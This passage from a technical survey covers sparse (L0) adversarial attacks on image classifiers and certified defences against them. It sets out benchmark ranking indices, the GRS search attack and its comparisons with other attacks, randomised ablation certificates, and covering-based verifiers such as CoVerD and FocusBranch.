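The calculation for networks is similar to the one for attacks. For each image, it uses the network on which the ensemble needed the largest perturbation. These maxima form the defence frontier, the curve of a hypothetical network that is as robust on each image as the most robust real one. A real network's index is the area under its curve divided by the area under the defence frontier.

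Suppose an ensemble needs 4, 10 and 16 features to fool network A on three images, and 12, 6 and 9 to fool network B. The defence frontier takes the larger number for each image, giving 12, 10 and 16, with an average of 12.67. Dividing each network's average, 10 for A and 9 for B, by the frontier's average gives indices of 0.79 and 0.71. A ranks higher because the 16 features needed for its third image raise its average. But with a budget of 5 features, the ensemble fools A on one image and B on none, so someone worried about very small changes might prefer B.

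The table gives the top five CIFAR-10 networks in the L0 ranking, with the index as a percentage. The labels come from *Adversarial Frontiers*, and similar labels in the σ-zero paper refer to different networks.

| Network | Trained against | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C16 | L0 changes | 72.6 | 72.2 | 72.2 |
| C9 | L1, L2 and L∞ changes | 60.8 | 63.9 | 64.6 |
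| C8 | L1 changes | 59.8 | 62.6 | 63.4 |
| C15 | L0 changes | 60.3 | 57.0 | 56.8 |
| C11 | L2 changes | 46.2 | 49.2 | 50.1 |

With 4,000 queries, C15 ranks third, half a point ahead of C8. With 8,000 queries it ranks fourth, 5.6 points behind C8, and with 12,000 it is 6.6 points behind. The descriptions of C15 and C16 match Zhong and Liu's sAT and sTRADES.

Some indices rise with more queries because the defence frontier falls too. C11's index went from 46.2 to 50.1. A stronger attack can't make a network look more robust, so the area under C11's own curve can't have grown, and the area under the frontier must have shrunk by at least 7%. C15's index fell even against this lower frontier, so the area under its own curve shrank by at least 12%.

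The attack index confirms that the smallest ensemble was too weak for these two networks in particular. With 4,000 queries, it scored 91.1 on C15 and 92.5 on C16, but at least 95.8 on each of the other 28 networks. An evaluation with few queries therefore overestimates the robustness of networks trained against sparse changes more than that of the others.

A high L0 ranking is a poor predictor of robustness to other kinds of change. C16 and C15 came 18th and 19th of 20 for each of L1, L2 and L∞ changes. C6 was the most robust network against L∞ changes but came 13th for L0.

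### Close to the frontier, but how close to the minimum?

Both indices depend on the attacks in the pool. In the earlier example, the frontier needed 4, 10 and 16 features on three images, but the true minima might be 2, 5 and 8. An attack that matched the frontier exactly would then score 1, though all of its perturbations would be twice as large as necessary. If someone added an attack that found the true minima, the first attack's score would fall to 0.44 without any change in its results. Scores from different pools, or from the same benchmark before and after an update, therefore aren't comparable.

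*Adversarial Frontiers* has only three L0 attacks in its pool, all of them gradient-based. Restarts and different target classes add variety, but they don't help much if a network's gradients are misleading. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool can't faithfully evaluate defences that obscure gradients, and suggest adding black-box attacks. C15's index barely changed between 8,000 and 12,000 queries, but this is weak evidence that it had reached its true value, because the extra queries went to the same three attacks.

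The same limitation applies to a shortcut they recommend. An evaluator who has tested an established network with 12,000 queries can test a new one with 4,000. If the new network's curve is lower everywhere, the evaluator can reject it, since more queries could only lower it further. However, the established network's curve is also only an upper limit, and a different attack might lower it below the new network's. This could easily happen if the established network were sAT. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that random search breaks far more images on sAT than σ-zero does.

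## 2026: one search attack against the ensemble, and rankings that reversed

In November 2026, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduced Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), an attack that uses the gradient to pick candidate pixels to change, then checks the true margin before keeping a change. A single run of GRS is designed to replace sparse-AutoAttack, the ensemble of two Sparse-PGD runs and the random search Sparse-RS.

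### Proposing a change and accepting it

The paper treats every attack with a pixel budget as a search over which pixels to change and what colours to give them. At each step, the attack generates a candidate and accepts or rejects it according to a fixed rule. Sparse-PGD computes its candidate from the gradient and always accepts it, while Sparse-RS draws its candidate at random and accepts it only if the loss improves.

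A simple model shows how much the acceptance rule can matter. Suppose that 50 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture are helpful, meaning that changing any one of them lowers the margin by the same amount, and that changing the others does nothing. The attack may change 20 pixels and succeeds once 10 of them are helpful. The gradient doesn't indicate which pixels are helpful.

Take a search that swaps one random pixel at a time and accepts only improvements. If j of its pixels are already helpful, a swap makes progress when it removes an unhelpful pixel and adds a helpful one, which has probability

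(20 − j)/20 × (50 − j)/1,004.

The search needs about 20 steps on average to find its first helpful pixel and about 45 to get from the ninth to the tenth. Finding all ten takes about 300 steps.

An attack that accepts every candidate loses helpful pixels as easily as it gains them, so it has to land on a good set by luck. The probability that a given set of 20 contains at least 10 helpful pixels is at most

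184,756 × (50/1,024)¹⁰ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁸,

where 184,756 is the number of ways to choose 10 pixels out of 20. The attack would need about 7 × 10⁷ steps, or 7,000 times the usual limit of 10,000.

Real gradient attacks usually get more information from the gradient than this model assumes, and the model leaves out pixels that work only together, like u and v in the earlier example. The model explains why random search still works when the gradient is useless, but not how the two kinds of attack compare when the gradient is informative.

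### What the gradient predicts

To find out how informative the gradient is, the researchers ran a trial version of their search on 12 CIFAR-10 and five ImageNet networks and stopped it partway. They measured the true effect on the margin of changing each unchanged pixel and of restoring each changed one, and compared it with the gradient's prediction. The table gives the correlations just before step 1,000. The last column shows how often the extreme colour indicated by the gradient was the best of the eight, which would happen 12.5% of the time by chance.

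| Networks | Size of effect, additions | Ranking of additions | Ranking of removals | Best colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine robust CIFAR-10 networks | 0.10 to 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.44 | 26% to 36% |
| sAT | −0.29 | −0.24 | −0.15 | 13% |
| sTRADES | −0.13 | −0.17 | −0.14 | 11% |
| Four robust ImageNet networks | −0.05 to 0.04 | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.63 to 0.65 | 15% to 23% |

The researchers drew five rules from these measurements:

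1. Accept a candidate only if the true margin falls.
2. Follow the gradient's ranking loosely when choosing pixels to add.
3. Follow it more closely when choosing pixels to restore.
4. Give each new pixel the extreme colour that the gradient indicates, and spend no later steps on refining it.
5. Don't propose the same pixel twice until the search has accepted a candidate.

A setting called the temperature, T, controls how closely the search follows a ranking. The search converts each pixel's predicted effect into a standard score z, which is how many standard deviations it is above the average, and picks pixels with probability proportional to e^(z/T). With T = 4, a pixel eight standard deviations above the average is about 7 times as likely to be picked as an average one. With T = 1, it is about 3,000 times as likely. GRS uses T = 4 for additions and T = 1 for removals.

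Additions need the higher temperature because the top of their ranking can be badly wrong. On two robust ImageNet networks, the gradient predicted that adding a pixel from the top 0.1% would lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but it raised the margin by 0.02 to 0.05. In tuning tests on two robust ResNet-50s, lowering the temperature for additions to 1 weakened the attack, leaving 13.0% and 11.0% of images correctly classified instead of 7.4% and 7.8%.

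The ranking of removals also helps explain why neither older attack is always better. Its correlation with the true effects was at least 0.36 on the five CIFAR-10 networks where Sparse-PGD beat Sparse-RS, and at most 0.25 on the seven where Sparse-RS won.

The gradient stays the same until the search moves, so without the ban on repeats, a search that had just rejected a highly ranked pixel would probably propose it again.

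### One step of the search

GRS starts from k random pixels with random colours. With a budget of 20, it first swaps 16 pixels at a time, then progressively fewer, down to one.

Suppose that late in a run the budget is three pixels and the margin is 0.40. Judging by the gradient, the changed pixels A, B and C lower the margin by 0.30, 0.10 and 0.02. With T = 1, GRS picks C for removal about 63% of the time and A 6% of the time. With T = 4, it picks A 23% of the time.

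For the addition, suppose GRS draws the pixel from the earlier example, with red, green and blue values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and a predicted drop of 0.47. GRS sets red to 1 and the other two to 0, restores C, and runs the network on the result. If the true margin is 0.31, GRS keeps the swap, clears its list of banned pixels and uses the new gradient for the next step. If the margin is 0.45, it undoes the swap, bans both pixels and draws another pair from the old rankings.

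Each step of GRS takes a forward and a backward pass, but GRS uses the new gradient only if it accepts the candidate. Around step 1,000 of the trial searches on CIFAR-10, an estimated 0.2% to 2.7% of single swaps would have lowered the margin, so most of the backward passes are probably wasted. A version that ran the backward pass only after accepting a candidate might need little more computation than Sparse-RS.

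### Eighteen comparisons

The main experiment covers 13 CIFAR-10 configurations and five ImageNet networks. Nine of the CIFAR-10 configurations use networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. Two more use sAT and sTRADES, and the last two use an ordinary network with budgets of 5 and 10 pixels. The budget was 20 pixels on the defended CIFAR-10 networks and 50 on ImageNet. GRS and each attack in the ensemble had 10,000 steps. The researchers compared attacks on the same images with McNemar's test, and they tuned GRS on separate images.

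They also tested σ-zero, PGD₀ and a newer attack. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) likewise combines a gradient ranking with greedy acceptance. It ranks the pixels once, at the original image, and visits them in that order. For each pixel it tries all eight extreme colours and keeps the best, so the margin never rises. It is mainly a black-box attack, so it normally takes the ranking from a substitute network, but it can also use the target network's own gradient.

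The table shows robust accuracy on the defended CIFAR-10 networks, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. For Sparse-PGD, it shows the result of the better of the two versions.

| Network | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Ensemble | GRS | σ-zero | PGD₀ | GreedyPixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞-trained, A | 10.0% | 9.2% | 7.6% | 5.0% | 23.4% | 21.4% | 50.5% |
| L∞-trained, B | 9.4% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 4.6% | 23.3% | 23.7% | 49.3% |
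| L∞-trained, C | 9.1% | 6.5% | 5.6% | 3.4% | 20.1% | 27.6% | 48.6% |
| L∞-trained, D | 8.7% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 3.1% | 18.8% | 25.7% | 48.2% |
| L∞-trained, E | 9.7% | 16.3% | 8.9% | 8.5% | 28.3% | 23.4% | 60.9% |
| L2-trained, A | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 26.9% | 15.1% | 58.4% |
| L2-trained, B | 15.4% | 18.2% | 13.7% | 11.8% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 63.1% |
| L2-trained, C | 8.5% | 13.3% | 7.5% | 7.9% | 31.3% | 20.6% | 58.0% |
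| L2-trained, D | 10.7% | 13.5% | 9.0% | 7.5% | 37.1% | 29.5% | 69.4% |
| sAT | 75.0% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 34.8% | 78.4% | 75.7% | 73.5% |
| sTRADES | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% | 85.8% | 85.1% | 83.3% |

The ImageNet results, with 50 pixels allowed, are closer. All the networks except the ordinary one had training against L∞ changes.

| Network | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Ensemble | GRS | σ-zero | PGD₀ | GreedyPixel |
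|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 5.7% | 48.2% | 42.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 5.3% | 6.5% | 4.2% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 26.7% | 19.0% |
| ResNet-50, A | 10.5% | 9.5% | 7.6% | 7.7% | 8.1% | 36.6% | 34.1% |
| ResNet-50, B | 10.6% | 9.3% | 7.6% | 6.7% | 6.9% | 29.7% | 31.5% |
| Transformer | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% | 37.2% | 55.1% | 58.6% |

GRS was significantly stronger than the ensemble in eight of the 18 settings, and in 17 it was stronger or within one percentage point. The exception was the L2-trained network A, where Sparse-PGD alone also beat GRS. Over all 13 CIFAR-10 configurations, GRS broke 455 images that the ensemble missed, and the ensemble broke 263 that GRS missed. At other ImageNet budgets, GRS was significantly weaker in one more case, the ordinary ResNet-50 with 100 pixels allowed (0.9% against 0.3%).

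If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, each step of GRS takes the equivalent of 3 forward passes, while each step of the ensemble takes up to 7. On CIFAR-10, GRS ran 3.7 to 5.0 times as fast as the ensemble's three attacks together. That comparison somewhat overstates GRS's speed advantage, because the researchers timed all three attacks on every image, while the actual ensemble skips images it has already broken.

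GRS uses three times as much compute per step as Sparse-RS, so giving both attacks the same number of steps favours GRS in that comparison. On sAT, Sparse-RS came within 0.4 points of GRS with a third of the compute. The paper has no results for Sparse-RS with 30,000 steps, but an early version of GRS gained two to three points on sAT and sTRADES when it ran for 23,000 steps instead of 10,000. With more steps, Sparse-RS might also close much of the gap on those networks.

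GreedyPixel's poor results come partly from how the researchers adapted it. To keep it within the budget, they used only the first k pixels of its ranking. It could then search for the best colours on those pixels, but it couldn't replace a badly chosen pixel. Greedy acceptance evidently isn't enough if the search can't change which pixels it perturbs.

### Most of the gain comes from checking

The researchers removed parts of GRS one at a time. The tests in the lower rows of the table start from the early version, which sets the temperature for removals to 4, allows repeated proposals and uses a quarter of its steps to refine colours.

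| Version | L∞-trained, B | L2-trained, A | sTRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRS | 4.6% | 6.4% | 58.0% |
| GRS, accepting every candidate | 26.1% | 24.4% | 87.2% |
| GRS, repeats allowed | 4.5% | 6.1% | 62.0% |
| Early version | 4.3% | 6.3% | 58.0% |
| Early version, pixels chosen at random | 4.8% | 7.6% | 59.1% |
| Early version, random colours | 5.4% | 8.8% | 60.3% |
| Early version, no use of the gradient | 7.5% | 12.2% | 61.8% |

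Greedy acceptance has by far the largest effect. Accepting every candidate instead left 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points more images unbroken on the five CIFAR-10 configurations in this test, and 9.1 to 24.0 points more on ImageNet. Adding greedy acceptance to Sparse-PGD might not help as much. Sparse-PGD also accepts every candidate, but it leaves only 9.4% of images unbroken on the L∞-trained network B, so its updates work far better without greedy acceptance than GRS's do.

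The gradient helps less, and its help comes more from choosing colours than from choosing pixels. This fits the measurements on most networks but not on sTRADES, where the gradient's rankings are reversed and its colours are no better than chance. Even there, every use of the gradient makes the attack stronger, and the paper doesn't explain why.

### Why σ-zero lost its lead

Cinà and colleagues had found σ-zero stronger than Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS on almost every network they tested. On the nine RobustBench networks above, it left 2.6 to 5.7 times as many images unbroken as the ensemble did. (For PGD₀ the range is 1.8 to 4.9.)

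Cinà and colleagues counted changed features, which σ-zero minimises, but the 2026 test counted changed pixels. The researchers ran σ-zero for 10,000 steps with its default settings and no budget, then checked whether the image it returned differed from the original in at most k pixels. Suppose σ-zero first finds a perturbation of 24 features in 8 pixels, then one of 21 features in 21 pixels. It returns the second because that one changes fewer features, and this counts as a failure at k = 20, even though the first would have passed.

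Pixel counting also favours Sparse-PGD, Sparse-RS and GRS, which all change whole pixels, while σ-zero treats every additional colour value as a cost.

Both papers include the ImageNet transformer, so the number of steps and the unit of counting can be examined separately. The table shows the model's robust accuracy. In the first two columns, Sparse-RS had twice as many steps as the other attacks.

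| Attack | 100 features, 1,000 steps | 100 features, 5,000 steps | 50 pixels, 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 21.2% | 22.7% | 37.2% |
| Sparse-PGD, better version | 33.7% | 33.8% | 30.5% |
| Sparse-RS | 54.1% | 51.2% | 40.3% |

Running the attacks five times as long changed little. Moving from 100 features to 50 pixels put Sparse-PGD ahead of σ-zero. Cinà and colleagues had measured 34.9% for σ-zero on this network with a limit of 50 features, so the looser limit of 50 pixels didn't help σ-zero. The two papers used different test images, which may explain a few points of difference but hardly a reversal this large.

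Steps matter more on CIFAR-10, where a longer run was enough for Sparse-RS to overtake σ-zero on one network even under a feature budget.

Looking for the smallest perturbation, rather than any perturbation within the budget, doesn't seem to be a serious handicap in itself. σ-zero was statistically level with GRS on the two robust ImageNet ResNet-50s, despite the change of unit from features to pixels. The 2026 test shows that σ-zero is a poor choice for measuring pixel robustness on CIFAR-10. Which attack is better at changing few features is still unclear from this test, because the researchers didn't run GRS with a feature budget or adapt σ-zero to count pixels.

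σ-zero's weak results on sAT and sTRADES also reflect its default settings, which work badly on networks trained against L0 changes. With better settings, it would probably leave fewer than 78.4% of images unbroken on sAT.

### What this means for ranking defences

With 20 pixels allowed, the measured robust accuracy of sAT is about 75% under Sparse-PGD, 78% under σ-zero, and 35% under either Sparse-RS or GRS. For sTRADES the figures are 81%, 86%, 61% and 58%, in the same order.

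The error on sAT also grows with the budget. With 5 pixels allowed, Sparse-PGD leaves 80.1% of images correctly classified and Sparse-RS leaves 73.0%. With 30 pixels, Sparse-PGD leaves 72.0% and Sparse-RS leaves 19.5%. A robustness curve measured with Sparse-PGD alone would be nearly flat over a range where the network loses most of its robustness.

This is a problem for the July 2026 ranking by Scionis and colleagues, which put sTRADES first and sAT fourth. None of their three attacks accepts changes greedily, and their index covers the whole curve, including the large errors at high budgets. sTRADES may well deserve first place anyway, since at 20 pixels it remains far more robust than the RobustBench networks under every attack in the table. Its lead over other networks and sAT's position among networks with similar scores are less certain.

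For networks without special training against sparse changes, a weak attack sometimes gives roughly the right order. σ-zero and GRS rank the same four of the nine RobustBench networks as least robust, in the same order. σ-zero ranks the L2-trained network D as most robust and GRS ranks it fourth, although GRS's scores for second to fourth place are too close to separate reliably. PGD₀'s ranking is much less accurate. It places the L∞-trained network D as third most robust, while GRS places it last.

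### Can one attack replace the ensemble?

Combining GRS with the ensemble lowers robust accuracy further in almost every setting. On sAT, robust accuracy falls from 34.8% with GRS alone to 31.9% with the combination, and on the ImageNet transformer it falls from 26.4% to 23.4%. GRS therefore misses some adversarial examples that the older attacks find.

Much of this gain may come from the extra searching rather than from the variety of attacks. Two runs of the early version of GRS use 6 units, while GRS and the full ensemble together use up to 10. Across the 13 CIFAR-10 configurations, the two runs gave lower robust accuracy than the combination on six, higher on six and the same on one. Where the combination was stronger, its lead was at most half a point, except on the L2-trained network A, where it was 1.2 points. When computation is limited, a second GRS run is usually a better choice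 than the ensemble.

The argument for keeping different kinds of attack is stronger for new defences. A network trained against GRS might resist GRS much better than other attacks, as sAT and sTRADES do with Sparse-PGD, and running GRS again probably wouldn't reveal this. An evaluator who can't compute gradients also needs other attacks, such as Sparse-RS, or *RLGPA* if the network returns only a label.

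Even GRS and the ensemble together can miss a large weakness. They leave sTRADES with a robust accuracy of 56.3% at 20 pixels. Zhong and Liu lowered it almost 10 percentage points further with two small patches, if they attacked the same trained network.

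## Certified L0 robustness, 2019 to 2026

Even the patch attack on sTRADES gives only an upper limit on its robustness, since a future attack may do better. A certificate avoids this uncertainty because it also covers changes that nobody has tried. But most certificates cover changes to only a few pixels, and the methods that work on unmodified networks can handle only small networks.

### How weak attacks affect certification

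Computing a certificate doesn't involve an attack, so a weak attack can't make the certificate look better or worse. Even a strong attack can't break a sound certificate, meaning one whose proof is correct. If an attack succeeds within a budget that an absolute certificate covers, the proof, the program or the assumptions must be wrong.

In tests by Deng and colleagues, the software library auto_LiRPA reported some images as verified even though adversarial examples within the budget were already known. The underlying method is sound, but the library's L0 code assumes that every input value lies between 0 and 1, and some networks take inputs on a different scale. Attacks are therefore a useful check on verification software.

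Weak attacks can distort comparisons between certified and uncertified defences. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi's certified defence guarantees a little over 50% accuracy at 8 pixels. An L∞-trained network from Madry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 96.0% against SparseFool at 15 pixels, so its accuracy against SparseFool at 8 pixels would be at least as high. Levine and Feizi also quote a gradient-free attack on Madry and colleagues' network with a median perturbation of 4 pixels, which means the network classifies at most half of the digits correctly once an attacker can change 4 pixels or more. If both attacks were tested on the same trained network, the certified defence is more robust than that network at 8 pixels, even though the SparseFool result makes it look far worse.

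A weak attack and a loose certificate both widen the gap between the largest certified budget and the smallest known adversarial example, so the size of the gap alone doesn't show which one caused it.

### Randomised ablation

Levine and Feizi's defence, randomised ablation, keeps a few randomly chosen pixels of an image, deletes the rest, and has a network classify what is left. It repeats this with thousands of random selections and predicts the class with the most votes. The network trains on images with deleted pixels, which have a special code to distinguish them from black ones.

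An attacker who changes k pixels can influence only the copies that keep at least one of those pixels. All other copies are the same as before, so their votes stay the same. If each copy keeps e of the image's d pixels, the share of votes for any class can therefore change by at most

Δ = 1 − C(d − k, e) / C(d, e),

where C(n, e) is the number of ways to choose e pixels out of n.

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. If each copy keeps 45 of them and an attacker changes 8, the probability that a copy omits the first changed pixel is 739/784. If it does, the probability that it also omits the second is 738/783, and so on. Multiplying the eight fractions gives 0.62, so Δ is about 0.38. The top class can lose at most 38% of all votes, so it is certain to keep a majority if it started with more than 88%.

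Running every possible selection would take too long, so Levine and Feizi estimate the vote from a sample. They use 1,000 copies to identify the top class and another 10,000 to calculate a lower limit on its share of the vote, with 95% confidence. Each certificate takes 11,000 forward passes and has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. When they repeated the calculation on MNIST and ImageNet with 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, the median certificates stayed the same.

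Each copy must keep enough pixels for the network to recognise the image, but few enough that most copies include no changed pixel. The table shows some of the results. The median includes misclassified images, which are treated as having no certificate.

| Dataset | Pixels kept | Ordinary accuracy | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20 | 90.3% | 3 pixels |
| | 45 | 96.7% | 8 pixels |
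| | 100 | 98.8% | 4 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 68.4% | 6 pixels |
| | 75 | 78.3% | 7 pixels |
| | 150 | 85.2% | 4 pixels |
| ImageNet | 500 | 52.8% | 0 pixels |
| | 1,000 | 61.0% | 16 pixels |
| | 2,000 | 62.5% | 11 pixels |

The certified defences reduce accuracy only slightly on MNIST, where an ordinary network reaches about 99%, but much more on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Ordinary networks of the same types reach 93.0% on CIFAR-10 and 76.2% on ImageNet, about 15 percentage points more than the defence with the largest median certificate.

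The median of 0 for ImageNet with 500 pixels kept is misleading because the defence misclassifies almost half of the images at that setting, which lowers the median. Among images with a certificate, the median is 63 pixels with 500 pixels kept, 33 with 1,000 and 16 with 2,000.

### Better estimates of the vote

Lee and colleagues published another L0 certification method in 2019. It replaces pixels with random values instead of deleting them, so the input doesn't show which values are original. Levine and Feizi estimate how much information each method keeps from an image of ImageNet's size, assuming for simplicity that all images are equally likely. When both methods keep about a tenth of the values, a copy with deletions carries about 116,000 bits of information about the original, and a copy with random replacements carries about 51,000. Lee and colleagues' median certificates were 4 pixels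 on MNIST and a single colour value of one pixel on ImageNet.

*Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) improved the certificates for randomised ablation. Levine and Feizi make the worst-case assumption that the runner-up receives every vote the top class doesn't. Jia and colleagues instead estimate each class's share of the votes separately and certify the prediction if the top class leads the runner-up by more than 2Δ.

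Suppose the top class has 75% of the vote on an MNIST digit and the runner-up has 10%, with 45 pixels kept. Under Levine and Feizi's rule, Δ must be below 0.25, which certifies 4 pixels. The actual lead is 0.65, so Δ can be as large as half of that, 0.325, which certifies 6 pixels.

The table gives the certified accuracy that Jia and colleagues measured on 500 images per dataset. Certified accuracy is the share of images that a method classifies correctly and certifies at the given budget. "Gaussian noise" is an L2 certificate converted to L0.

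| Method | CIFAR-10, 1 pixel | CIFAR-10, 5 pixels | ImageNet, 1 pixel | ImageNet, 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 11.8% | 0.0% | 22.6% | 0.0% |
| Random replacement | 18.8% | 0.0% | 33.8% | 7.0% |
| Ablation, original estimates | 70.4% | 61.0% | 60.2% | 58.6% |
| Ablation, separate estimates | 74.6% | 63.6% | 63.4% | 60.8% |

Deleting pixels makes a much bigger difference than estimating the vote more carefully. Jia and colleagues also tightened the bound slightly by using the fact that the number of possible copies is finite, but this had a negligible effect on the results.

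Their method can also certify that the correct class stays among the top three, which is useful for services that return several suggestions. With 5 pixels changed, they certify this for 78.0% of CIFAR-10 images and 69.2% of ImageNet images.

The certified CIFAR-10 figure of 63.6% at 5 pixels can also be compared with the robust accuracy of sAT, an uncertified defence. At 5 pixels, sAT's robust accuracy is 80.1% under Sparse-PGD, which is 16.5 percentage points higher. Under Sparse-RS it is 73.0%, and the lead shrinks to 9.4 points. A better attack could reduce the lead further or eliminate it, because it could lower sAT's figure but not the certified one.

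### Why 8 pixels and 31 pixels are so far apart

The bound explains part of the gap on MNIST between the median certificate of 8 pixels and the median attack of 31. When each copy keeps 45 pixels, a change to 12 pixels could affect more than half of all copies. The bound therefore can't certify more than 11 pixels, even if the network classifies every copy of the original image correctly.

Better mathematics alone won't raise this ceiling much. Jia and colleagues prove that their bound for the top class is tight if it uses only the vote shares. For any larger number of changed pixels, some network with the same vote shares would change its prediction or end in a tie. The actual network may still be robust to that many changes, but proving it would require information about the network beyond its vote shares.

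The attack probably explains much of the rest of the gap. Levine and Feizi used the gradient-free Pointwise attack on 275 digits. They quote a median of 22 pixels for the Binary ABS classifier under the same attack. Croce and colleagues later used Sparse-RS to fool Binary ABS on 51% of digits with a budget of 12 pixels, so the classifier's true median is 12 or less. If the Pointwise attack overestimates by the same factor on randomised ablation, the figure of 31 should be about 17. That would still be above the ceiling of 11, so neither a better attack nor a better estimate of the vote is likely to close the gap alone.

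### Proving many sets of pixels safe at once

Randomised ablation certifies a new classifier built from thousands of votes. An exact verifier instead tries to prove that an ordinary network is robust without modifying it. The verifier has to cover every set of pixels an attacker could choose, and for an MNIST digit the number of sets grows from 1.6 × 10¹⁰ at four pixels to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ at six.

*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) describes how an earlier verifier, Calzone, reduces this number. If no change to a set of 50 pixels can alter the network's answer, no change to any five of those pixels can either. One proof for 50 pixels therefore verifies about 2.1 million sets of five. Calzone searches for a collection of large sets, called a covering, in which every set of five pixels lies inside at least one large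 set.

A small example of a covering is the Fano plane, which has seven points, here called A to G, and seven sets of three:

ABC, ADF, AEG, BDG, BEF, CDE, CFG.

Every pair of points appears in one of these sets, so seven proofs are enough to cover all 21 pairs.

Calzone tests each large set with a fast method that replaces the network's ReLU units with linear bounds. These bounds can be so loose that the test fails even when the network is robust to changes in those pixels. When the test fails, Calzone divides the set into smaller ones and tests those. If the test still fails on a set of five pixels, Calzone switches to mixed-integer linear programming, a slower exact method that treats every ReLU unit as either on or off. With enough time, Calzone either proves that the network is robust on the image or finds an adversarial example.

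Larger sets require fewer tests, but more of those tests fail. Calzone therefore first tests 400 random sets of each size, then uses the success rates and running times to choose the sizes that should take the least time overall.

Even so, Calzone often can't finish a five-pixel problem within five hours, partly because its coverings contain too many sets. Shapira and colleagues report that its five-pixel coverings are 8.4 times as large as the Schönheim bound, a general lower limit on the number of equal-sized sets a covering needs. Much better coverings exist, but only for particular numbers of points, which don't match common image sizes.

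Their verifier, CoVerD, gets around this by starting from an efficient covering with more points than the image has pixels, then deleting the extra points. For example, deleting points E, F and G from the Fano plane leaves

ABC, AD, A, BD, B, CD, C,

which still covers every pair of the points A to D. The remaining sets have different sizes, but the verifier doesn't need them to be equal. For five pixels, CoVerD's coverings are 15% smaller than the Schönheim bound, which applies only to sets of equal size.

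On images where the network is robust, CoVerD was on average 2.8 times as fast as Calzone at four pixels and 5.1 times as fast at five. It also verified some six-pixel cases within 42 minutes, while Calzone's tests had stopped at five.

### Counting only the changes an attacker can make

CoVerD still overestimates what an attacker can do. When it tests a set of 50 pixels with a budget of five, its linear bounds allow all 50 to change at once. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) replaces these with a bound that allows at most five of the 50 to change.

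Linear bounds still work for the set of images within an L0 budget, even though the set is non-convex, because a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen derive the exact hull for an L0 budget k. In a greyscale image, the size of each pixel's change divided by the largest change possible in that direction is a number from 0 to 1. An image lies in the hull if all its pixel values are valid and these numbers add up to at most k.

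The linear bound itself doesn't require constructing the hull, because sorting the pixels finds the minimum, as it does for a linear classifier.

In one of their examples, a unit computes 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃. Each input can range from −1 to 1, and two of the three may change. The unit's value starts at 3.95, and changing y₁, y₂ or y₃ alone can lower it by at most 1.4, 3 or 11.55, respectively.

- If all three inputs may change, the lower bound is 3.95 − 15.95 = −12.
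- If only the two with the largest drops change, it is 3.95 − 14.55 = −10.6.
- If the bound uses the L1-like limit on the total change but ignores the limits on individual values, it is 3.95 − 2 × 11.55 = −19.15.

The tighter bound of −10.6 proves that the output of the small network containing this unit stays above 0, while the bound that lets all three inputs change allows the output to fall to −1.

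The third bound is the loosest of the three, even though the L1-like region has almost the same volume as the hull when there are many pixels. This is because the region has a few sharp corners where one input moves twice as far as its limits allow.

The tightest of the three bounds is too loose to use unless the problem is divided into smaller sets. On a CIFAR-10 network, Calzone had proved 61 of 70 correctly classified images robust to any one-pixel change. The new bound, applied to the whole image at once, proved none of them robust. Inside CoVerD, it let the verifier use larger sets and sped up the hardest benchmarks by 1.24 to 7.07 times, with a geometric mean of 3.16. These tests allowed five hours per image on eight GPUs.

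### FocusBranch

Deng and colleagues' verifier, FocusBranch, can also divide the problem by assuming that the attacker changes a particular pixel. If the attacker can change up to five pixels of an MNIST digit, the verifier can first try to prove all five-pixel changes safe at once. If this fails, it considers 784 cases, one for each pixel the attacker might change, with the other four changes left open. Proving a single case safe rules out attacks on about 15.5 billion sets of five pixels.

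The individual cases are easier to prove because they restrict the attacker. Suppose that, under the linear bounds, the five most damaging pixels can lower a margin of 1.0 by up to 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.12. Together they can lower it by 1.02, so the first attempt fails. In the case where one of the five changed pixels is a corner pixel that can lower the margin by at most 0.01, the largest total drop is 0.91, so the margin stays at 0.09 or more.

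If FocusBranch can't prove some of these cases, it moves on to pairs of pixels, skipping every pair that includes a pixel it has already proved safe. If 30 of the 784 cases remain, it checks only 435 pairs instead of 306,936. It continues with sets of three, four and five pixels, and uses the exact method only on sets of five that it still can't prove safe. More than 92% of the images it verified never needed the exact method.

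FocusBranch can also divide the problem with coverings, as CoVerD does. Before it starts, it samples cases of different kinds and selects the approach with the shortest estimated running time. One of these approaches corresponds to CoVerD with the convex hull bound.

Deng and colleagues tested FocusBranch on 13 networks and measured the share of candidate cases it verified. A candidate case is a correctly classified image for which neither σ-zero nor a verifier has found an adversarial example within the budget. With a budget of five pixels, FocusBranch verified 87.2% of the candidate cases on six fully connected networks, while CoVerD with the convex hull bound verified 42.5%. On five convolutional networks, the figures were 85.9% and 61.4%. Both verifiers had 30 minutes per image and four graphics processors. FocusBranch took an average of 75 seconds per verified case on the fully connected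 networks and 151 seconds on the convolutional ones.

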